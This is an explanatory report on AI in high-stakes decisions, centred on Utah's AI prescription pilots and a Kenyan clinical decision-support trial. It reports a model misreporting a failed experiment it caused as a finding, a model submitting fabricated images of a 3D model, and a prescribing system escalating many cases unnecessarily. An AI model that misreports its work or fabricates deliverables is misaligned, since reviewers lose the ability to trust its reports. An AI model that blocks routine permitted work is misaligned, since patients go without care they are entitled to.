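# Societal risks of human-level AI in healthcare, finance, education and law enforcement

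## What is a high-stakes decision, and what does "human-level" AI mean?

Institutions now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who receives medical treatment, who gets a loan, what grade a student earns and whom the police arrest. They have used software for some of this work for decades, mostly to calculate scores. Newer systems read records, write reports and operate other software, and they perform some tasks about as well as a trained professional. The risks to society include discrimination, errors that are hard to undo, and a loss of public trust in these institutions.

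*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and found that writers used the same word to mean different problems and also gave a single problem several names. Twenty-seven of the frameworks did not define the type of AI they covered. The type matters here because a credit score and a program that can close a bank account go wrong in different ways.

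A high-stakes decision is one that can seriously affect a person's health, money, education or liberty and that is hard to reverse. In healthcare, an insurer may refuse to pay for cancer treatment. The patient may win an appeal two months later, but the tumour will have had that time to grow. In finance, an applicant who is refused a mortgage may lose the house to another buyer. A student wrongly found guilty of cheating in a final exam may be denied a degree. A wrongfully arrested person may spend a night in a cell and perhaps lose their job. The boundary is not always clear. Booking hospital appointments is mostly routine office work, but the software that does it can also determine how long someone with a suspicious lump waits for a scan.

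### From data to appeal

Most high-stakes decisions go through the same steps, and an error can occur at any of them. One example is prior authorization, the approval a doctor must get from an insurer before the insurer will pay for a treatment. A doctor might request an MRI scan of a patient's spine.

The insurer starts with the request form, the diagnosis codes and the patient's past claims. If the patient paid privately for physiotherapy, the claims will not show it, and the patient will appear not to have tried the cheaper remedy yet. The insurer often has no direct record of what it wants to know, so it uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another. For example, it may use past spending as a proxy for severity of illness.

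Software then turns the data into a score, or a person or an AI system reads the file and forms a judgement. Suppose the score is 0.62, an estimated 62% chance that the scan meets the insurer's rules. Somebody must then set a threshold, the score above which a system flags, refuses or (as here) approves a case. The insurer would refuse this scan with a threshold of 0.70 but pay for it with a threshold of 0.60. Managers choose the threshold, and so choose whether they would rather wrongly refuse scans or wrongly approve them.

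The next step is the action, in this case a letter of refusal, which may be the only step the patient sees. The last step is appeal. A formal right to appeal is of little use without contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a decision, understand it and have it changed. For example, a patient who does not know that the insurer overlooked the physiotherapy will not think to send the receipts.

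### Scoring models, language models and agents

Three kinds of system could handle the MRI request. One is a scoring model, which takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number or a category based on patterns in past cases. It cannot use any information outside those inputs, but it is comparatively easy to examine because an auditor can run thousands of old cases through it and count the mistakes.

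A large language model is an AI system trained on text. It can read records, answer questions and write reports. It could read the doctor's covering letter, find the sentence about private physiotherapy and draft a reasoned assessment. It could also misread the letter or add details that appear nowhere in the file. Even if it explains its answer fluently, the explanation may not match how it reached that answer.

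An agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as filing a form or sending a message, as well as answer questions. Given the same request, an agent might retrieve the patient's records, compare them with the policy, enter a refusal and email the patient. If it misreads the records or the policy, it can wrongly refuse the request before any employee has seen the mistake. Products can also combine types of AI, as when an agent uses an old scoring model as one of its tools and inherits that model's faults.

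Most of the documented harm in the four sectors comes from scoring models, while most new deployments use language models and agents. The evidence on scoring models is still useful, because bad data and badly chosen thresholds cause harm whatever software is used. It is much less useful for understanding invented facts or unwanted actions.

### False alarms, misses and the base rate

A false positive is a case that a system flags but should not have, and a false negative is a case that it should have flagged but did not. The number of each depends on the system's accuracy and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that should be flagged.

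Suppose a university uses a detector to check 10,000 essays for work that students did not write themselves. If 1% of the essays are dishonest and the detector is right 99% of the time on both honest and dishonest work, it will catch 99 of the 100 dishonest essays. It will also wrongly flag 1% of the 9,900 honest essays, which is another 99. Half of the university's 198 accusations will therefore be wrong.

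The general rule is short. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of true cases that the system catches and *f* the share of other cases that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). With *s* at 99% and *f* at 1%, only the base rate changes in this table:

| Base rate | True cases in 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
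|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 92% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |

So a detector that works well in a department where cheating is common can be useless in one where it is rare. Overall accuracy isn't much help in judging the detector either. In the middle row, the detector is right about 9,900 of 10,000 essays, but a detector that never flagged anybody would be right about just as many.

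Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A stricter setting might cut the false alarms from 99 to 20 but miss ten cheats instead of one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each error does and who suffers it. In policing, the base rate can be tiny. Suppose a camera is used to search for a dozen wanted people among 100,000 railway passengers. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag about a thousand innocent travellers, so the rate must be far below 1% for the system to be useful.

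### Human-level on which task?

For these decisions, human-level AI means AI that does a given professional task about as well as a skilled person. Being human-level at one task does not imply being human-level at a related one. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI systems on the research group Epoch AI's own work, by the standards it applies to employees. They dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. Epoch has partly automated that step. On the remaining tasks, the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks.

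In one failure they describe, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a major finding about those models' abilities. The models they tested did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that calls for judgement. Newer models still fall short of the employee standard. In a follow-up report, Hong (2026) tested six systems, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met it.

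A broader measure is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built from 240 real freelance projects. The projects span 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The top score has risen very fast, from 2.5% of projects in October 2025 to 16.1% by July 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, whose release that November was announced in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), raised it to 41.3%, which still leaves more than half the projects below the standard. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that the next two models in Anthropic's comparison scored about 21%, and warns against reading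 the index as the share of jobs that AI can do.

The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length doubled every four months on METR's original chart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extends the chart with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The tasks are largely software work, and METR (2026) has described an earlier version of the suite as a test of research and software engineering skills. Models did worse on open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff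 judged none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend is more certain than any single estimate in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum writer's reanalysis, found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon reported as ten hours could therefore be anywhere from about four to 23 hours.

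### From the benchmark to the clinic and the police station

AI agents perform more modestly in daily work than on benchmarks, even inside the companies that build the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how its own researchers use coding agents, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the main result, that the agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) estimates that benchmarks imply agents can complete tasks with 80% success that are 33 times as long as OpenAI sees internally and 41 times as long as Google sees. These ratios are rough because he extrapolated the benchmark figure from a general index of capability. His explanation for the gap is more persuasive. He argues that test designers favour tasks that a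 machine can mark right or wrong, while much real work can't be marked that way.

Much of the work in a clinic or a police station also lacks a checkable answer or a complete set of facts. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A detective deciding whether a witness is credible has no known answer to check the decision against, then or later. AI systems do very well on written diagnostic cases, but someone has already selected the facts in those cases. On a ward, a patient may forget to mention a drug, and the old records may be in another hospital's computer.

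A benchmark score also depends on the setup in which the model is tested. For the July results on the Remote Labor Index, 新智元 reports, a second AI agent played a demanding client and sent work back for correction, and Claude Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. An insurer with thousands of requests a day is unlikely to pay for a similar setup. An average over all cases can also hide poor results for some people. Slattery and colleagues put unequal performance across groups in a separate category from deliberate or careless unequal treatment.

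Tasks also differ in how reliable a model must be. A model that succeeds half the time on a long programming job can be worth using because the programmer runs the tests and discards the failures, but nobody can discard a wrongful arrest in the same way. To know whether a system is good enough, a hospital has to test it on its own patients, with its existing records and staff, and count each kind of error separately.

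### Four levels of delegation

The harm that an error does also depends on the delegation level, meaning how much of the decision the AI holds. There are four, and the MRI request could fall under any of them:

1. The AI advises. An employee of the insurer reads the request along with the AI's assessment and makes the decision.
2. The AI decides and a person reviews every case. The refusal goes out only after an employee has approved it.
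3. The AI decides and a person reviews a sample. Most refusals go out unread.
4. The AI decides alone.

An institution can set different levels of human review for different outcomes. An insurer might let the AI approve scans on its own but require a doctor to review every refusal. This protects patients from wrongful refusals, while the insurer pays for wrongful approvals.

The level in practice can differ from the level on paper. An employee who must confirm 400 refusals in an eight-hour shift has just over a minute for each. Under that pressure, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it, can reduce the review to almost nothing. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Of the risks that Slattery and colleagues coded by cause, 21% fell into a residual group where the harm arose from people and AI together or the source did not make clear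 which of them caused it.

Sampling is better at revealing patterns than at catching individual mistakes. If the university in the earlier example reviewed a random 2% of its 10,000 essays, reviewers would read 200 and could expect to find about two of the 99 by honest students that the detector had flagged. They might well notice that something was wrong with the detector, but the other 97 students would still be accused.

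A second AI used as the reviewer could read everything, but it can also overrate the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried this on the Remote Labor Index, the automated judges overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold, according to 新智元. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fabricated images of a 3D model, and a reviewer could have discovered this only by opening the model file. At the fourth level there is no reviewer, so the institution learns of a mistake when the affected person complains. By then, that person may have met the same mistake at other institutions if they use the same AI model.

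## Which decisions are being handed to AI, and how far?

Banks and trading firms have handed over the most decisions, mostly to older kinds of software. A scoring model can refuse a card payment while the customer is still at the till, and no employee looks at the case unless the customer calls. Hospitals, schools and police forces usually require, at least formally, that a person review the software's output before it affects anyone. Language models and agents can do far more than scoring models, but they generally have less authority over high-stakes decisions.

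Arrangements vary more in healthcare. Insurers and hospitals increasingly use AI in prior authorization and claims, according to *The AI Arms Race In Health Insurance Utilization Review* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026). Medicare, the US federal insurer for older people, is testing AI in a programme called WISeR. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, is at an earlier stage. *Roles for AI in Implementation of Medicaid Work Requirements* (Mello and Nagireddy, 2026) reports that six state agencies have decided to use AI to recheck who qualifies and 21 states are considering it.

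Utah has gone unusually far in letting AI take part in treatment. The company Doctronic runs a system there that renews prescriptions, and doctors were still checking its work seven months in (Fierce Healthcare, *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). Another company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in September 2026 in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The state has also approved a tool that helps diagnose dental problems from X-rays (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026) and a mental health app for school districts (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *ElizaChat*). *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the state's medical board, lists a physician's licence for AI, with a "digital residency", among its long-term ideas.

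Rows marked "usual practice" in the table's last column describe what is common in that sector rather than a documented case. These rows are less certain, and some institutions do things differently.

| Sector | Decision | Delegation level by late 2026 | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Diagnosis from dental X-rays | Advises | On trial | Managed Healthcare Executive |
| Healthcare | Triage of scans | Advises, by moving urgent scans up the queue | In use | Usual practice |
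| Healthcare | Prescription renewal | Decides, and a doctor reviews every case | On trial | Fierce Healthcare |
| Healthcare | First prescription for acne | Decides, and a doctor reviews every case in the first stage | On trial | ASCO AI in Oncology |
| Healthcare | Payment approval | Varies between insurers | In use | Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues |
| Healthcare | Medicaid eligibility | Not settled | Proposed; six agencies committed | Mello and Nagireddy |
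| Healthcare | Medical practice under an AI licence | Not settled | Proposed | State of Utah |
| Finance | Consumer credit | Decides routine applications alone | In use | Usual practice |
| Finance | Insurance claims | Pays simple claims alone; staff handle disputes | In use | Usual practice |
| Finance | Fraud flags | Blocks payments alone | In use | Usual practice |
| Finance | Trading | Places orders alone, within limits that people set | In use | Usual practice |
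| Education | Marking | Scores some standardised tests, and people review a sample | In use | Usual practice |
| Education | Admissions | Advises, by sorting or summarising applications | In use at some universities | Usual practice |
| Education | Misconduct | Advises, by flagging essays | In use | Usual practice |
| Education | Safety alerts | Advises, by flagging worrying messages | In use | Usual practice |
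| Education | Referral of distressed pupils | Advises, by recognising when a pupil needs a person | On trial | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
| Law enforcement | Identification | Advises, by listing possible matches for a face | In use | Usual practice |
| Law enforcement | Patrol allocation | Advises | In use; some forces have dropped it | Usual practice |
| Law enforcement | Release risk | Advises a judge, through a score | In use | Usual practice |
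| Law enforcement | Report writing | Drafts, and an officer reviews every report | In use | Usual practice |

Software that selects which cases people see does more than advise them. A lecturer decides what to do about an essay that a university's detector flags, but usually nobody investigates an essay that the detector passes, so the detector has in effect decided that case alone. School safety alerts work the same way.

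### How Utah's prescription pilot works

Utah's pilot with Doctronic is a good place to see delegation in stages because the state publishes its agreement with the company and some of the results. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office and the relevant regulator can set aside a state rule for one company for up to 12 months and extend the exemption twice, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, the state made exceptions to its laws on professional licensing, scope of practice and telehealth prescribing, among others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. Federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the Food and Drug Administration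 had signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires patients who ask for a prescription renewal to first acknowledge a notice that they are dealing with AI. The system verifies the patient's identity and existing prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug still works. If the answers fit the guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the answers conflict with the guidelines, or the case is too complex, it must pass the patient to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point.

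The scope is narrow. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list includes about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The system can't start a new drug or change a dose.

The state's plan has three phases, which the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out:

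1. A doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The renewal goes straight to the pharmacy, and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards.
3. Clinicians review a random sample.

The first phase matches the second delegation level, and the third phase matches the third level. The second phase falls between them, because a doctor may find a mistake only after the patient has taken the pills. Accounts differ on how much is reviewed in that phase. Healthesystems describes a review of every decision for 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic plans to check 10% of cases.

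The state has also tightened the requirements for leaving the first phase. The pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own, and the office must still approve the move. Under the old rule, a rarely requested drug could have advanced based on renewals of quite different drugs.

### The first five months of data

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Doctronic's system recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. Doctors judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

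Out of 100 requests, then, the AI and the first doctor agreed on about 85. In about six, the AI would have renewed a drug when the doctor wanted to know more. In about nine, it called in a doctor unnecessarily. The office welcomed the caution and said it was in no rush to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would probably reduce the unnecessary referrals, but it could also lead the AI to renew more drugs when a doctor would want to know more.

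When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This procedure could only raise the agreement rate, because only disputed renewals got a second opinion. But it also shows how much doctors differ, since the second doctor sided with the AI in about two-thirds of disputes. Similarly, according to the State of Utah's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

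The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient did not mention a new kidney disease, the AI and the doctor could both miss it, and the case would count as agreement.

The office acknowledges this gap in its memorandum. A pharmacy record shows which prescriptions a patient has collected, but not their blood pressure, their kidney function or a specialist's decision to stop the drug. The office also accepts that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers, but argues that ordinary practice has similar gaps. Covering doctors work through queues of renewal requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. The comparison is fair for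 a single refill but weaker for repeated renewals, so the state also limits how many a patient can receive before seeing a clinician in person or by telehealth.

The office considered requiring access to full medical records, but about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might have excluded the people with the most to gain. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason when they decline.

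### The medical board's demand and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In its letter, the board argued that no renewal is merely clerical, because each one is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without these checks, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years.

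The state refused the next day, replying that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that a doctor was approving every renewal, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This was a good answer for the first phase, but the board's objection is stronger for the later phases, when a renewal can reach the patient before any doctor has read it. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

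In response to concerns from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards about particular drugs, the office removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and the painkiller ingredient butalbital from the pilot. For blood thinners, it proposed that the system ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal and call a doctor if the patient reports any. Fierce Healthcare reports that the office and the medical board have since formed a joint working group.

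About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that the office "does not yet have robust evidence on benefits". The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. Praise for features such as round-the-clock availability and support for several languages was anecdotal. The state planned to measure most benefits in later phases, once it knew more about safety. That order is cautious, but it means the office may have to decide whether to loosen review before it knows how much patients gain.

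### Where the pilot stands and who has joined

Fierce Healthcare reported seven months after the January launch that Doctronic was still in the first phase. The office says the pilot runs from October 2025 to October 2026 and that continuing it would require a new decision. Neither source reports Doctronic sending out renewals without a doctor's prior approval.

Two other companies have agreements for prescription renewals. Legion Health covers psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, and its system must call in a clinician if it detects signs of suicidal thinking, mania or pregnancy. August AI will handle routine renewals but had not begun by early October. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires doctors to agree with Legion's system in more than 98% of its first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement rate of 91%, or 97% by a more generous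 measure, would not meet the first requirement. The figures may not measure the same thing, but regulators have not yet settled on how much agreement is enough.

Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because the AI assesses a new complaint and chooses the treatment. It works from photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and it can select only from topical treatments approved in advance. The pilot excludes children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors check a sample each week. The office describes stricter review at the start, with two independent doctors reviewing every prescription, and less frequent review later, first weekly and then monthly.

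Expect Fitness, the fifth company, will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women. It also had not started by early October. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the pilots of Nolla, August AI and Expect Fitness could all eventually run without human review.

### Why institutions delegate

Staff shortages are the most common reason for using AI in Utah's documents. The office reports that most Utah counties have a shortage of mental health providers, leaving up to 500,000 residents without adequate access. Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, accepts in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that the problems behind the pilot are real and expects them to grow as rural clinicians become scarcer and public support for insurance shrinks.

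Cost is a related factor. Mello notes that doctors usually receive no payment for renewals that patients request by email. Renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The clinic and the patient want much the same thing from a renewal. In prior authorization, the insurer's interests can diverge from the patient's, because the insurer saves on staff when software handles a request and saves again when it denies the request.

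A law requires 44 state Medicaid programmes to start rechecking millions of people against new work requirements by January 2027, and to do so at least every six months instead of once a year. Mello and Nagireddy think that AI could help states cope with the extra work, but that rolling it out too hastily or too broadly could add to the harm the new rules do.

Speed matters to patients as well as managers. A new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while an AI system can assess a renewal request in minutes. The office also cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Renewal software could prevent only some of those deaths. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, a figure that includes patients who can't afford the drug.

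The last reason is consistency. Doctronic's system checks for drug interactions at every renewal, however many requests arrive that day, whereas a tired doctor might skip the check. The disputes between Doctronic's reviewers also suggest that a patient's result can depend on which doctor reads the file. Software can reduce this variation, but it will also repeat any mistake in its rules.

These reasons for bringing in AI are also reasons to stop reviewing its work. As long as a doctor must approve every renewal, the doctor's time limits how many patients the system can serve and how quickly. Most of the savings come in the later phases, so companies and short-staffed clinics have a constant incentive to reach them.

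### Which decisions come within reach

The Utah pilot depends on asking a patient questions and making sense of the answers, which a scoring model could not have done. Language models let institutions hand over to AI decisions that rest on conversation and free text, and much of the professional work in all four sectors involves such decisions. A bank could use one to read a small firm's explanation of a bad year before deciding on a loan, and a university could use one to assess a student's written appeal. An AI agent could also carry out the decision.

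In Utah's pilots, AI went from renewing a doctor's prescription in January 2026 to choosing a first treatment in September. The State of Utah asked the medical board in its slides to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. The office says it will demand more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, but that "nothing is excluded forever". Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, if its system proves safe.

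Even a more capable model cannot account for a blood test missing from the records it receives, so access to records may do more to make renewals safe than a better model would. A better model also would not resolve questions of legal authority. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

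Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a product after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again, TechTarget reports. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed a licensing framework with common standards for deciding when an AI system is ready to practise.

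## What benefits have trials found?

Trials that follow real patients have generally found smaller benefits from AI than tests on written cases have, and some have found none. Most of the evidence is about accuracy, such as how often a system names the right disease in a written case. A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it and the treatment works, so a regulator that licensed AI systems to practise would want to know whether patients do better with them.

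### Diagnosis in simulated cases

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, the subject of Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), has outperformed doctors by some of the widest margins. Most earlier medical AI processed a patient's symptoms, laboratory results and scans all at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO works step by step, selecting questions, choosing tests based on the answers, and revising its hypotheses as results come in.

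Microsoft built the test from 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published since 2017 (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*). The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order medical tests or commit to a single diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers each request, and reveals a finding only in response to the right question or test. When someone orders a test that the published case does not mention, the model makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Doctors who checked 508 of these replies found none that gave the diagnosis away. Another language model marks the final answer out of five, and a mark of four or more counts as correct.

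MAI-DxO is a single language model that plays a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases and another picks the tests. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little, and the last checks the panel's work for consistency.

The results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO solved 83% of the journal cases, according to the Korean news story *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). Generalist doctors solved 22% from memory and 36% when they could use textbooks and the internet. On more typical cases from US emergency departments, the AI scored 80% and the doctors 47%. In the 2025 version of the study, visits and tests cost about $2,400 per case for an MAI-DxO setting with 80% accuracy, compared with about $2,960 for the doctors.

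The 36% is the fairer comparison for the journal cases, since doctors look things up at work. But hospitals usually give cases this hard to specialists or to a team, and 박 notes that the study did not include them. Every patient in the journal set also had an illness puzzling and serious enough to publish, while most people with a fever do not. A system tuned to find rare diseases could send many of them for needless tests. Microsoft has begun a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that should show how much of the lead remains with real patients.

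Other work on emergency diagnosis suggests a narrower gap between AI and physicians. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model given patients' profiles and histories reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested AI on real patients at a much larger scale. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the officer's notes during the visit. A green mark means the tool found no problem, and a yellow one comes with advice that the officer can ignore. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can still reject its advice.

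In the first version of the tool, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the checks automatic. In early testing, the new version raised red alerts too readily over gaps in the patient's history, so the developers relaxed the threshold to keep clinicians from ignoring the alerts.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool across 39,849 patient visits. Independent doctors who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. That is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error in every 18, and one fewer with a treatment error in every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference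 that could be due to chance. Staff of Penda, which runs the clinics, and OpenAI, which supplied the model, wrote most of the study, so an independent test would be useful.

A mostly new team, which still included Penda staff, then ran a randomised trial at 16 of the clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that the trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They counted treatment failures, such as death or symptoms that did not resolve, over the next 14 days.

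Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). That interval ranges from 45% lower odds to 8% higher odds, so the trial did not establish that patients benefited.

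### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

It may seem odd that the AI group had slightly more failures in the raw count and fewer after adjustment. This can happen when the two groups attend different clinics. The invented figures below show an AI that cuts failures by a fifth at both of two clinics:

| Clinic | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 40 of 4,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
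| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 128 of 4,000 (3.2%) |
| Both together | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) | 136 of 5,000 (2.7%) |

The AI looks harmful in the last row only because most of its patients went to the clinic where failures were common, an effect called Simpson's paradox.

Random assignment usually prevents such imbalances, but it works best with large numbers, and the Kenyan researchers randomised 103 clinicians rather than thousands of individual patients. Patients were unevenly divided between the groups at some clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. The estimated effect favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each clinic's estimate was very uncertain.

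The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model and is still compatible with no effect. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which comes from this figure. In absolute terms, the researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

### Better records, and advice that clinicians often ignored

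The trial found clear improvements in what clinicians wrote down. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. The odds that the panel approved were 74% higher for diagnoses and 71% higher for treatment plans in the AI group. The AI group's notes were also more complete.

Better notes do not always mean better care, because the software may have prompted clinicians to record examinations they would have done anyway, such as checking a child's ears. For specific conditions, Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly, gave malaria drugs without a positive test, or diagnosed high blood pressure and malnutrition. However, some of these groups were small. Only 315 patients had the kind of fever that the antibiotic comparison covered.

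The panel also reviewed 1,000 visits in which the tool had raised a red alert, its most serious warning:

| What the panel examined | Result in 1,000 visits |
|---|---|
| The AI's advice | Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, neutral in 40, unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 |
| What the clinician did | Followed it fully in 195, partly in 573, not at all in 232 |
| The clinician's choice to follow it or not | Justified in 284, not justified in 716 |

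The advice was usually sound, but clinicians followed all of it in fewer than one visit in five, which may partly explain why patients did not clearly do better. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the others are seldom wrong. Forcing clinicians to comply would be a poor remedy, since they would also follow the bad advice in the other 42 visits.

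A benefit to patients would also be hard to detect in this setting. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many people who visit a primary care clinic would recover whatever the clinician did. His colleague Bilal Mateen told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so it had less room for improvement than a weaker clinic. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might give better advice, though that would not by itself persuade clinicians to take it.

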